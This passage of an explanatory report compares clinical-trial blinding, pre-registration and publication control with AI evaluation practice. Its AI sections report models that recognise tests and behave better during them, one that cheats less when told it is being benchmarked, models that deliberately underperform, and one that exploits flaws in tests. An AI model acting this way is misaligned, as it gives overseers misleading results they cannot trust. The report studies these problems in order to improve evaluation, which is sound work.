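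Other differences between trials could hide a real effect of blinding. Trials that imitate ordinary medical practice are often unblinded, but they may also find smaller benefits because they enrol a wider range of patients and control treatment less strictly. This would partly offset any exaggeration caused by the lack of blinding. Some trials described as blinded also lose their blinding along the way, which makes them more like the unblinded ones. MetaBLIND also had to leave out questions that researchers had studied only with blinded trials, which may be the ones where bias is most likely.

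The trials with two sets of assessors are unusual too. Fifteen of the 21 tested surgery or another procedure, and none had a clearly objective outcome. Their results probably apply to similar trials but are weaker evidence about, for example, trials of a blood pressure drug.

Researchers still disagree about when blinding matters most. The obvious expectation is that it matters most for subjective outcomes, and BRANDO supports this. Hróbjartsson and colleagues found a difference in the expected direction, but it could have been due to chance. In MetaBLIND, the estimates moved slightly the other way as outcomes became more subjective. *Association Between Risk-of-Bias Assessments and Results of Randomized Trials in Cochrane Reviews* (Savović, Turner and colleagues, 2017) covered 2,443 trials and found that those without adequate blinding exaggerated effects, but not consistently more for subjective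 outcomes than for deaths. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) rated the evidence from between-trial comparisons as low certainty and the within-trial evidence as moderate certainty.

The within-trial evidence deserves more weight on whether knowing the treatment can change an assessor's verdict, and it clearly can. How often this happens across medicine is much less certain. Blinding could matter even if the average effect were near zero, because enthusiastic assessors in one trial and overcautious ones in another could make both results wrong in opposite directions, and the errors would cancel out in the average. MetaBLIND had too little information to tell whether unblinded trials vary more. Moustgaard and colleagues advise researchers to keep using blinding where feasible, at least until someone repeats their study.

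### Measuring whether the blind held

Researchers sometimes check a blind by asking participants which treatment they think they received. Bang's blinding index turns the answers from one arm, or treatment group, into a single number:

Bang's index = (correct guesses − incorrect guesses) ÷ everyone in the arm

"Everyone" means all who answered, including those who said "don't know". Suppose that in the pill arm of the knee trial, 60 patients correctly guess that they got the pill, 20 wrongly guess the placebo and 20 don't know. The index is (60 − 20) ÷ 100, or 0.40. If the 20 wrong answers were pure guesses, about 20 of the right answers probably were too. The other 40 patients who answered correctly, 40 per cent of the arm, seem to have identified their treatment by more than chance.

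The index runs from −1, when everybody guesses wrong, to 1, when everybody guesses right, and random guessing would produce 0. There is no agreed cutoff for successful blinding. *Does different information disclosure on placebo control affect blinding and trial outcomes?*, a study of acupuncture trials, counted an arm as unblinded at 0.2 or above, whereas *Between-group differences in resting-state functional connectivity within the brain's extended triple-network*, a chiropractic trial, accepted values up to 0.30. The pill arm exceeds both cutoffs, but with only 100 patients, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.24 to 0.56, so the result is clear by the first cutoff and less certain by the second.

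The placebo arm's score can change the interpretation. If the placebo patients also score 0.40, patients in both arms can tell what they are taking, and the blind has failed. If they score −0.40, most of them wrongly believe that they have the pill. Patients in both arms then believe much the same thing, perhaps out of optimism, so their expectations can't explain much of the difference between the arms. James's index, an older alternative, combines both arms in one figure and would make these two cases harder to tell apart.

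Bang's index assumes that patients who don't know which treatment they received are equally likely to guess either one. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* criticises this assumption because an optimist may guess "drug" regardless. The problem is worse in a trial that gives the drug to three in four patients, because a patient who knows the odds should guess "drug" even if the blind is perfect.

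A second difficulty is that patients who feel better tend to conclude that they got the real treatment. Many correct guesses at the end of a trial may therefore mean that the drug works rather than that the blind failed. For this reason the CONSORT checklist does not include a test of blinding. Asking patients to guess before the treatment has had time to help avoids some of this confusion.

### When patients can feel the treatment

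Even a perfectly matched placebo can't keep a trial blind if the drug has obvious effects, a problem researchers call functional unblinding. As a partial remedy for milder cases, ICH E9 suggests not showing the trial's doctors test results that would reveal the treatment. If the knee pill changed a blood marker, for instance, a central laboratory could withhold the readings from them. This doesn't help when patients notice the effects themselves, as with a drug that causes hallucinations.

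Trials of psychedelic drugs for depression and addiction have an extreme form of this problem. *Psychedelic-Assisted Therapies for Psychosocial Symptoms in Cancer* reports that participants and therapists in some of these trials guessed the treatment correctly more than 90 per cent of the time. *Psilocybin in Neuropsychiatric Disorders* reports that in one trial of psilocybin, the active compound in "magic mushrooms", 79 per cent of the placebo group correctly identified their treatment after the first session. Bang's index for that group would be between 0.58, if everyone else guessed wrong, and 0.79, if everyone else said "don't know", both far above the usual thresholds.

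Correct guesses can bias the comparison through both groups. Patients who know they received psilocybin may expect to recover, and their therapists may treat them with more enthusiasm. Patients who know they got the placebo may be disappointed, particularly if they volunteered in the hope of taking a psychedelic. If their depression worsens as a result, the drug looks more effective than it is.

*Psychedelic Safety and Clinical Outcomes Across Exposure Patterns* cites a 2026 review of 112 randomised psychedelic trials, fewer than a third of which had checked whether the blind held. It also describes an attempt at a fairer comparison, between psychedelic trials and open trials of ordinary antidepressants, in which every patient knew the treatment. With knowledge of the treatment roughly equal on both sides, depression outcomes did not differ by a statistically significant amount. This suggests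 that functional unblinding accounts for some of psychedelics' advantage over placebo, but the two sets of trials enrolled different patients and measured outcomes at different times.

Researchers have tried placebos with noticeable effects of their own, such as niacin, a vitamin that makes the skin flush and tingle, or a low dose of psilocybin. Neither comes close to the experience of a full dose of psilocybin. Ketamine trials that use midazolam as the placebo have the same problem, because midazolam is a sedative that does not alter perception the way ketamine does.

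Another approach is to confuse participants about what they might be taking. In *A Randomized, Double-Blind, Placebo-Controlled Single-Ascending-Dose Study to Identify a Subperceptual Dose*, the researchers told healthy volunteers that they might receive a placebo or any of five drugs, including ibuprofen and a stimulant, but gave them only psilocybin or placebo. A volunteer who felt slightly odd therefore had several possible explanations. The trial was looking for doses too small to notice, and the deception would be much less convincing at a dose that causes visions. This approach also requires researchers to mislead people while asking for their consent.

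Some researchers doubt that blinding is the right goal for trials of psychedelics. *Psilocybin-Assisted Therapy in Psychiatry* points out that if the experience itself helps patients recover, a trial that dulls or disguises it may remove part of the treatment. *A Tragedy of Errors*, a critique of psychedelic research on alcohol addiction, draws a parallel with disulfiram, a drug that makes people very ill if they drink. Blinded trials have not shown disulfiram to be better than placebo. Its benefits appear mainly in open trials, probably because patients are afraid to drink only if they know they are taking the drug.

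The parallel between disulfiram and psilocybin is useful but incomplete. Doctors intend disulfiram to work through the patient's knowledge of taking it, so an open trial measures what they want to know. With psilocybin, they also want to know whether the drug does more than raise patients' hopes, which an open trial cannot show. *Psychedelic assisted psychotherapy (2020–2025)* argues that functional unblinding doesn't invalidate psychedelic trials but makes the size of the benefit hard to interpret. It recommends that researchers plan from the start to record participants' expectations and their guesses about which treatment they received.

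Psychedelic trials can still use random assignment, allocation concealment and independent raters who do not know who got the drug. These measures prevent doctors from steering patients into one group and stop the raters' hopes from affecting the scores. They give less protection against the effect of the patients' hopes, because a rater assessing depression has to rely largely on what the patient says.

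## Blinding applied to AI evaluation

Most of the people blinded in a clinical trial have a counterpart in AI evaluation. The developer corresponds to the sponsor, the graders to the outcome assessors, and the model to the patient.

| Who is blind | What evaluators hide | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The test questions | Private test sets are common, and two projects have piloted secure hardware |
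| Graders | Which model or study group produced an answer | Some randomised studies do this |
| Model | The fact that it is being tested | Evaluators try, but recent models often recognise tests |

The secure hardware also hides the developer's model from the evaluator. This doesn't reduce bias, but it protects trade secrets, and developers are unlikely to take part without that protection.

### Keeping the questions from the developer

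Contamination occurs when a test's questions or answers get into a model's training data, so that the model can reproduce an answer without working it out. Suppose a model can solve half the questions in a 100-question test without having seen them before. If 20 have leaked, it might get all 20 right plus 40 of the other 80, and score 60 per cent instead of 50.

Developers often contaminate their models by accident, because test questions posted online end up in the text they collect for training. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of the 31 models it examined. It also cites a 2026 study by Schaeffer and colleagues in which contamination inflated scores more in larger models.

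A developer usually wants a low score on a test of dangerous abilities. If the questions leak, training the model to refuse them would make it look safer than it is.

The usual defence is a private test set. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises that keeping questions, answers or both private reduces the risk. This works well for models whose weights anyone can download, since evaluators can run them on their own computers. To test a proprietary model, evaluators normally have to send their questions to the developer's servers. Developers can promise in a contract not to log or reuse the questions, but evaluators cannot easily check whether they keep that promise.

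FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred very hard mathematics problems, was private in this sense, yet one developer, OpenAI, had most of the answers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, announced the benchmark in November 2024. The more than 60 mathematicians who contributed signed confidentiality agreements and were told not to email the problems or work on them in online editors. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25 per cent, when no earlier model had passed 2 per cent. The same day, a new version of Epoch's paper acknowledged OpenAI's support. Many contributors had not known about the connection, according to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

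Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI had the questions and solutions, except for 50 problems whose solutions Epoch would withhold. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. In reply to the LessWrong post, a member of Epoch's staff added that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. Epoch's lead mathematician thought the o3 score was legitimate but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on the held-out problems, which it was still preparing.

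A developer can keep a promise not to train on a test and still tune its model to that test. It could run every experimental version of the model on the problems and keep whichever changes raised the score, without the problems ever entering the training data. Several commenters on the post made this objection, and one of the contributing mathematicians asked how anybody could check that OpenAI had kept even a written promise.

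The released version of o3 scored about 10 per cent when Epoch tested it in April 2025. This doesn't show that OpenAI misused its access. The released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, and OpenAI may have given its version more computing time or used a different set of problems. OpenAI had run its December test in-house, as Epoch's lead mathematician noted in a comment quoted under *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, so Epoch's result alone could not settle the matter.

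The held-out problems offer a more direct check. If OpenAI's access had inflated its scores, its models should do better on the problems whose solutions it can see than on the held-out ones. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* report this comparison for two later models. Tier 4 contains FrontierMath's hardest problems.

| Model and problems | Solutions OpenAI can see | Solutions held out |
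|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1 to 3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

Both Tier 4 results count against the suspicion because scores were higher on the held-out problems, though those problems may happen to be easier. The ten-point gap in Tiers 1 to 3 fits the suspicion, but its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −5 to 25 points, so it is consistent with both no advantage and a large one. Reliably detecting a ten-point advantage would take nearly 400 problems in each group, more than the whole benchmark contains. Testing a rival company's model on the same two groups would at least show whether one group is harder, since that company has seen neither.

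### Secure enclaves

To evaluate a proprietary model, the evaluator must either reveal its questions to the developer or obtain the model's weights. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argued that existing methods neglect the evaluator's privacy in particular.

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer chip. The hardware encrypts everything in the enclave's memory, so even the company that owns the computer cannot read it. The chip also produces a signed fingerprint of the software inside, a step called attestation. Before sending in anything secret, each side can check that the fingerprint matches the software it agreed to.

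In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, tried this out with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe the procedure:

1. Anthropic and the institute each set up a server holding its own asset (a model or a set of questions), plus a mock version in the same format with invented contents.
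2. A researcher wrote the evaluation code using the mock versions. The researcher then submitted it with rules about what could enter the enclave, what could leave and when the code could run.
3. Staff at both organisations read the code, checked the enclave's fingerprint and signed their approval without seeing the other side's real asset.
4. The servers sent the real assets to the enclave through encrypted channels. The enclave ran the test, sent the result to the researcher and shut down, which erased what was left.

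With everybody on one call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the data and running the test took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run. Half an hour is tolerable for a fixed list of questions, but it would seriously hinder red-teamers if they needed fresh approval every time a model's reply gave them a new idea.

Neither the model nor the questions in the pilot were secret. GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's models, and the institute's questions were five rows of a biology dataset. The researcher could also see the model's whole architecture, which a developer would want to hide. A large model would need many enclaves working together, and the timing of messages between them might leak information about the model. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges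 that the pilot did not reach the main goal of protecting two organisations' real secrets.

A second project got further in August 2026, when Google DeepMind allowed outsiders to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small proprietary model, in an enclave. One tester was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), the non-profit where Miles Brundage now works. AVERI used reserve prompts, which no model had ever processed, from a benchmark run by MLCommons, an industry consortium. Singapore's AI Safety Institute separately tested how readily the model produced content that would be harmful in Singapore. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reported that Google could not see the prompts and the evaluators could not see the weights.

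The evaluators still had to trust Google a good deal. An enclave's guarantees depend on the cloud provider and the chip maker not colluding against the user, and Google was both the cloud provider and the owner of the model under test. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report. AVERI could not inspect all the code that ran Gemini, because some of it was proprietary and the team judged it too much work to replace. AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement. A stricter version would use another company's cloud and an independent verifier.

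The project calls this "double-blind evaluation", which can mislead anyone who knows the term from medicine. Here it means that two organisations hide their property from each other. AVERI's own staff graded the outputs, and an enclave does not prevent graders from knowing whose model they are judging or a model from detecting that it is being tested.

The technique may become more common, since NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on privacy-preserving evaluations that should inform voluntary standards. An enclave could also give evaluators the "de facto white-box" access that Casper and colleagues proposed, if the developer approved code that examines the model's internals.

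### Hiding the source of an answer from the graders

Blind grading is probably the easiest part of medical practice to copy. In the hypothetical test of 30 hacking puzzles, the graders knew which verdict on the six near misses would keep the model below the developer's threshold. Somebody outside the grading team could have replaced the model's name on each transcript with a random code and mixed in transcripts from older models. The graders would have learned the threshold, and which model each code stood for, only after their scores were final. The near misses would have been just as hard to judge, but the graders would not have known which definition of success favored the developer.

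Randomised studies of human uplift need blind graders for the same reason drug trials do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices attempted five laboratory tasks. Some could use AI models and others only the internet. The trial was investigator-blinded, but the novices knew whether they had an AI model. About 5 per cent of the AI group and 7 per cent of the internet group completed the core sequence of tasks, a difference chance could easily explain. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant.

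Blinding the graders doesn't remove every bias from such a trial. People who volunteered in the hope of using the AI may try less hard if they're assigned to the group without it, like disappointed placebo patients in a psychedelic trial. Written plans would also be harder to grade blind than laboratory results, because a chatbot's prose style can reveal which group wrote them.

Many evaluations now use an AI model as the grader, since people cannot read thousands of answers. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) asked models to choose the better of two answers and found that they tended to favour the first. When the researchers swapped the order, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in only about 65 per cent of cases. Some models also preferred longer answers that added nothing. A grader may also favour its own work. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize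 and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that the better a model was at recognising its own text, the more it preferred that text. Removing the author's name from an answer would therefore not blind a grader that can recognise the style.

These experiments used models that are now old, but a more recent study, *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), found a related problem. Six models judged whether transcripts came from a test or from real use, and all six rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts as the most like real use. Which model wrote a transcript explained 11 per cent of the variation in scores, when ideally it would have explained none. The judges treated transcripts from their own model family much like the others, so a grader can respond to a model's style without favouring its own family.

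Some of these biases have simple remedies. An evaluator can present each pair of answers in both orders and count a win only if the verdict stays the same. The International Network's guidance is to check graders for bias, use the same graders and criteria for every model, and compare automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample. The human graders need to be blinded, because otherwise their agreement with the automated grader may only show that they share its bias.

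### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. A model may recognize a test by a contrived temptation or an unusually tidy task, much as participants in the trial for colds could recognize the real treatment by the taste of zinc.

Researchers can measure a model's ability to recognize tests by showing it transcripts and asking which ones came from tests. They usually report AUROC, the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1. In 2025 Needham and colleagues tested nine frontier models on 1,000 transcripts, and the best scored 0.83. In 2026 Li and colleagues tested 12 models on 746 newer transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the three commercial families.

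Converting these scores to Bang's blinding index shows how high they are. If a model's ratings of test and real transcripts followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.89 would mean about 81 per cent correct answers for both kinds of transcript. The index would then be about 0.6, at least twice the cutoffs used in the acupuncture and chiropractic trials. But asking the question makes a model look for clues it might otherwise ignore, so Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper bound on what models notice unprompted. They also had to assume that the models answered honestly.

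Evaluators can also check a model's output for remarks about testing. During the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, the rate of such remarks rose from 20 to 80 per cent, according to Anthropic figures that Li and colleagues cite. But a model may detect a test without mentioning it, so some researchers examine its activations instead. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found signals in six open-weight models that separated test prompts from ordinary ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 in each.

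Anthropic applies a similar method to its own models. For Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it found signs that the model was aware of being tested in about 29 per cent of the transcripts from its main behavioural tests, according to the summary in *Evaluation Awareness*. The model showed clear awareness in 7.6 per cent of individual conversation turns, but its output did not mention this in about six out of seven of those turns.

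*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the figure for Mythos 5.2 in November was 43 per cent, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic counted only transcripts in which the internal signals connected awareness to a concrete choice by the model, so the figure is not comparable with the one for Mythos Preview. The pseudonymous critic cheema complains that the system card gives little information about how much those choices changed the results, or in which direction.

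### What a clean result is worth

Suppose a model takes a forbidden shortcut in 10 per cent of real tasks, and an evaluator gives it 50 test tasks. If the model behaves in tests as it does in real use, the chance that the evaluator sees no shortcuts is about 0.5 per cent, so a clean result would be strong evidence of good behaviour. If the model instead recognises 80 per cent of the tests and takes no shortcuts in those, the expected rate falls to 2 per cent and the chance of a clean result rises to 36 per cent, which makes a clean result weak evidence.

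A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, which makes its results hard to interpret. Apollo Research tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and could not rule out that its low rate of deception was "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness" (Fortune, 2025). The model generally behaved "unusually well" after identifying a test, according to the system card, quoted in Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*. Anthropic chose not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios that tempted it to commit blackmail or murder, because it did not trust the results to represent real behaviour (quoted in Willison, 2025). *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give any alignment assessment of one model in 2026 for the same reason.

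A bad result can also be misleading. A model may break rules in a simulation because it detects that nobody will get hurt. In capability tests, some models have deliberately underperformed, and others have used their knowledge of the test to find the answers.

A model that recognises a test may not change its behaviour, though, and the evidence on how often it does is mixed. In an informal experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs on a task designed to invite cheating. When told in one added sentence that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated in 7 per cent. The same sentence hardly affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent. Peralice did the work in a couple of days, used this sentence in only one environment, and calls the findings very tentative.

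By contrast, Knecht and colleagues, whom *A Calibrated Instrument* cites, found that saying they were being tested had little effect on what reasoning models did. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that the term covers several distinct things, so a safety claim should specify which one the evaluator measured. The two findings are compatible, because remarking on a test is different from changing behaviour, and models differ. Peralice's experiment measured behaviour directly, and an evaluator could repeat it cheaply on any model before relying on a result that shows no problems.

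### How far a model resembles a trial participant

A patient who guesses their treatment and a model that detects a test can both distort results, because they may respond to being studied instead of to the treatment or task. Researchers can ask patients to guess their treatment and models to guess whether they are being tested, then report how often the guesses are right.

Patients in a clinical trial know they are in one because they consented to it. Blinding hides only which treatment they received. An AI evaluator has to hide the existence of the test, which is much harder, especially from models whose training data may include descriptions of earlier tests.

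A clinical trial also compares two groups, so the effects of hopes that patients in both groups share mostly cancel out. A test of whether a model deceives its users often has no comparison group. Without one, if the model behaves better in every test than it does in real use, the evaluator can't measure that difference and correct for it.

Evaluators can run the same model thousands of times from the same starting point, with and without a clue that it is being tested. This gives them a great advantage over doctors, who can't erase a patient's memory of one treatment before repeating it. Evaluators can also intervene inside the model. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved during tests as it did with real users. This needs white-box access, which developers rarely give outsiders. Success is also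 harder to judge in a model that nobody has deliberately trained this way, because the evaluator doesn't know how it would behave outside a test.

Evaluators can also make tests more realistic. OpenAI researchers have taken real conversations, removed the last reply and had a new model write a replacement. An outside evaluator would need the developer's records of user conversations to do the same. Sharing those records would raise privacy problems and make the evaluator more dependent on the developer.

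Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, says the model should behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. If training achieved this consistency, blinding the model would hardly matter. Evaluators would still have to establish that training had achieved it, and peralice's result is a reason to doubt that it did for Fable 5.2.

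### Secret tests and outside checking

Keeping a test secret from developers also keeps it from researchers who might find mistakes in it. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review of FrontierMath flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems a month later and removed another 12. These 147 problems made up 42 per cent of the benchmark, which had been in use for a year and a half. The public could see only 12 problems. Mathematicians elsewhere would probably have found many of the errors sooner if they had been able to see the problems.

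Secrecy also makes evaluations hard to repeat, although the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers' model evaluations to be reproducible. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors protect their criteria against gaming but make their procedures transparent and reproducible wherever feasible. Epoch similarly publishes its instructions to the model, its code and the 12 sample problems. Outsiders can therefore check how Epoch runs the test, but they can learn little about errors in the other problems.

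A second evaluator could check those under a confidentiality agreement, or rerun the test on the same version of the model, much as the engineering colleges in Gujarat repeated other auditors' readings. Secure enclaves could also help, because attestation would show that both runs used the same software. Every extra reader adds some risk of a leak, but a few independent reviewers would add much less risk than giving the questions to a developer.

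An evaluator can also publish its questions after retiring them. Critics could then examine old results in full, and developers would gain nothing from seeing the answers. The evaluator would need new questions of similar difficulty, which are expensive when experts have to write them. One commenter on the LessWrong post estimated that FrontierMath cost between $400,000 and $2 million to create.

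## Plans fixed in advance and control over publication

Blinding protects a result while people collect and judge the data, but the trial's sponsor can still choose which results to report afterwards. Suppose the company behind the knee pill measures ten things, such as pain, stiffness and walking speed, and the pill affects none of them. If the ten measurements are independent, the chance that at least one shows a statistically significant difference at the usual 5 per cent level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, about 40 per cent. The company could present that measurement as the point of the trial, or publish nothing and run another trial.

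The main protection in medicine is pre-specification, which means fixing and recording the questions, methods and pass criteria before anyone sees the results. Other rules limit who sees results early and who controls the final paper.

### Registering trials

The US National Library of Medicine opened a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. Registration became hard to avoid in 2005, when a group of leading medical journals began refusing papers on new trials that were not registered before the first patient enrolled. An entry names the sponsor, the treatments, the planned number of patients and the primary outcome, which is the measurement that decides whether the trial succeeded. The site keeps old versions of each entry, so readers can see whether a sponsor changed its primary outcome during the trial.

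Since 2007 US law has also required sponsors of many drug and device trials to post their results, normally within a year of collecting the last data on the primary outcome. *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) examined 4,209 trials that were due to report. Sponsors had posted results on time for 41 per cent of them, and on time or late for 64 per cent. The government could fine late sponsors more than $10,000 a day but had never done so.

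Journals don't reliably compare papers with the original plans either. In the COMPare project, Goldacre and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials in five leading journals and found that 58 had discrepancies that called for a correction letter. Registration didn't prevent these problems, but it let outsiders count the missing results and switched outcomes.

### Locked plans and early looks at the data

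A registry entry is too short to settle every choice, so statisticians write a longer analysis plan that specifies, for example, how to handle data from patients who drop out and which statistical test to use. Under ICH E9, the guidance on trial statistics, statisticians should finish this plan before anyone breaks the blind, and the trial team should record both dates.

In long trials, a small data monitoring committee of outside doctors and statisticians often reviews the results early, in case the treatment is harming people or works so well that withholding it would be wrong. A separate statistician, who has no other part in running the trial, receives the treatment codes and prepares the unblinded report. The committee discusses it in a closed session and then advises the sponsor to continue, change or stop the trial, normally without revealing the figures. If the sponsor's own statistician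 prepared the report, she might see that the pill was failing on pain but helping with stiffness, and this could influence her when a colleague proposed changing the primary outcome.

Even an honest committee can be misled by looking often. Suppose the knee pill does nothing, and the committee tests the results after every 40 of the 200 patients, stopping as soon as p falls below 0.05. A single test at the end would produce a false positive in 5 per cent of such trials. With five tests the figure is about 14 per cent, because random variation has five chances to cross the line. (Five unrelated trials would give 23 per cent, but here each test reuses the earlier patients.)

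A stopping boundary corrects this by requiring stronger evidence at each look. The version O'Brien and Fleming proposed in 1979 is very strict at first and relaxes towards the end.

| Patients so far | Chance of a false positive by now, testing at 0.05 each time | p-value needed to stop under O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5.0% | 0.000005 |
| 80 | 8.3% | 0.0013 |
| 120 | 10.7% | 0.008 |
| 160 | 12.6% | 0.023 |
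| 200 | 14.2% | 0.041 |

If the treatment has no effect, the total chance of meeting one of these thresholds across the five looks is 5 per cent. A small drawback is that a trial that runs to the end with p = 0.045 no longer counts as positive.

Orexigen, the maker of the weight-loss drug naltrexone-bupropion, compromised a trial of the drug by disclosing early results. *Effect of Naltrexone-Bupropion on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events* (Nissen et al., 2016) reports that about a quarter of the way through, 35 patients on the drug and 59 on placebo had suffered a heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death. Orexigen made these figures public in a patent filing, and they seemed to show that the drug protected the heart. By the halfway point the totals were 90 and 102, which means the drug group had done worse between the two analyses, with 55 events to 43. The trial ended early, so nobody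 learned what the full data would have shown.

### Antidepressants in the journals and at the FDA

Turner and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, measured how far published evidence can differ from the full record. Companies seeking approval for a drug must give the FDA their trial plans and results, whether or not they publish them. Turner's team obtained the agency's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, covering 12,564 patients, and looked for each trial in medical journals.

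| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published in line with the FDA | Published as positive despite the FDA | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read every published paper would have seen 51 trials, 48 of them (94 per cent) apparently positive. The FDA considered 51 per cent of the full set of trials, published and unpublished, positive. The average benefit was also about a third larger in the journals, at 0.41 standard deviations against 0.31 in the FDA's data, though the drugs still beat placebo on the full evidence. Turner and colleagues could not tell how many of the missing papers the companies had never submitted and how many the journals had rejected.

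*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examines how results changed after trial registration was introduced. It covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, none of which had registered their outcomes, 17 (57 per cent) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published later, all of which had registered their outcomes, two (8 per cent) did.

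The study can't show that registration caused all of this drop. It compares two periods, and other things changed between them. For instance, ordinary care for heart patients improved, which left new treatments less room to help, and researchers may have tested the most promising ideas first. The sample is also small and comes from one funder in one branch of medicine. Kaplan and Irvin did rule out a few rival explanations, including a shift from placebo to active comparison treatments. Their best evidence for registration is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. Without a primary outcome declared in advance, the researchers could have presented those benefits as the main result.

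### Who owns the paper

Registration reveals when a trial's results go unpublished, but it doesn't help a researcher whose contract forbids publication. In 1987 Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, agreed to compare the thyroid drug Synthroid with cheaper versions. The manufacturer funded the study under a contract that barred her from publishing without its written consent. She found the drugs equivalent. The company that by then sold Synthroid attacked the study and threatened to sue, and Dong withdrew her paper from the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in January 1995, shortly before it was due to appear. It came out in 1997, about seven years after she finished the research.

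Universities now commonly refuse to let sponsors control publication. *Academic Medical Centers' Standards for Clinical-Trial Agreements with Industry* (Mello, Clarridge and Studdert, 2005) reports that more than 85 per cent of the 107 US medical schools surveyed would not let a sponsor revise a manuscript or decide whether to publish it. Sponsors usually get a fixed period to read the draft, remove confidential information and file patents, which can delay publication but not prevent it. However, half of the schools would let the sponsor draft the manuscript.

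### Written plans for AI evaluations

Kalkar and colleagues propose that an evaluator record its plan before testing begins, then document and justify every later change. The final report would separate the results of planned tests from exploratory findings. Under these rules, the hypothetical evaluator with 30 hacking puzzles would have had to decide whether breaking in without copying the file counts as success before testing, rather than after seeing six near misses. It would also have had to give a written reason for dropping the ten long intrusions.

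Guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also treats preregistration as best practice. Its glossary defines preregistration as documenting, reviewing and approving the experiments, and even draft reports of the results, before the evaluator sets up the model. The definition does not require the evaluator to make the plan public. The guidance covers only automated tests, mostly of capabilities, and leaves out red-teaming and tests of AI agents. Members intend to cover agents next, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

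The Network is more specific about tuning. Evaluators usually adjust their prompts and settings to get a model's best performance, and if they tune on the same questions they use for the reported score, that score will overstate the model's ability. The guidance suggests setting aside 20 to 30 per cent of the questions for the final test and not looking at them until the tuning is over. This works for a test with a thousand questions, but with 30 puzzles it would leave six to nine, and a score of five out of nine is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 27 to 81 per cent.

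OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) recommends that reports disclose the claim under test, the exact system, the budget, and the checks for cheating and other distortions. It does not cover registering plans or who may publish, but two of its examples make a good case for fixing plans in advance. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about six hours after reviewers disqualified successes that the model had achieved by exploiting flaws in the tests. In the other example, the UK AI Security Institute raised a model's budget on simulated networks from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes). Performance improved by up to 59 per cent and was still rising.

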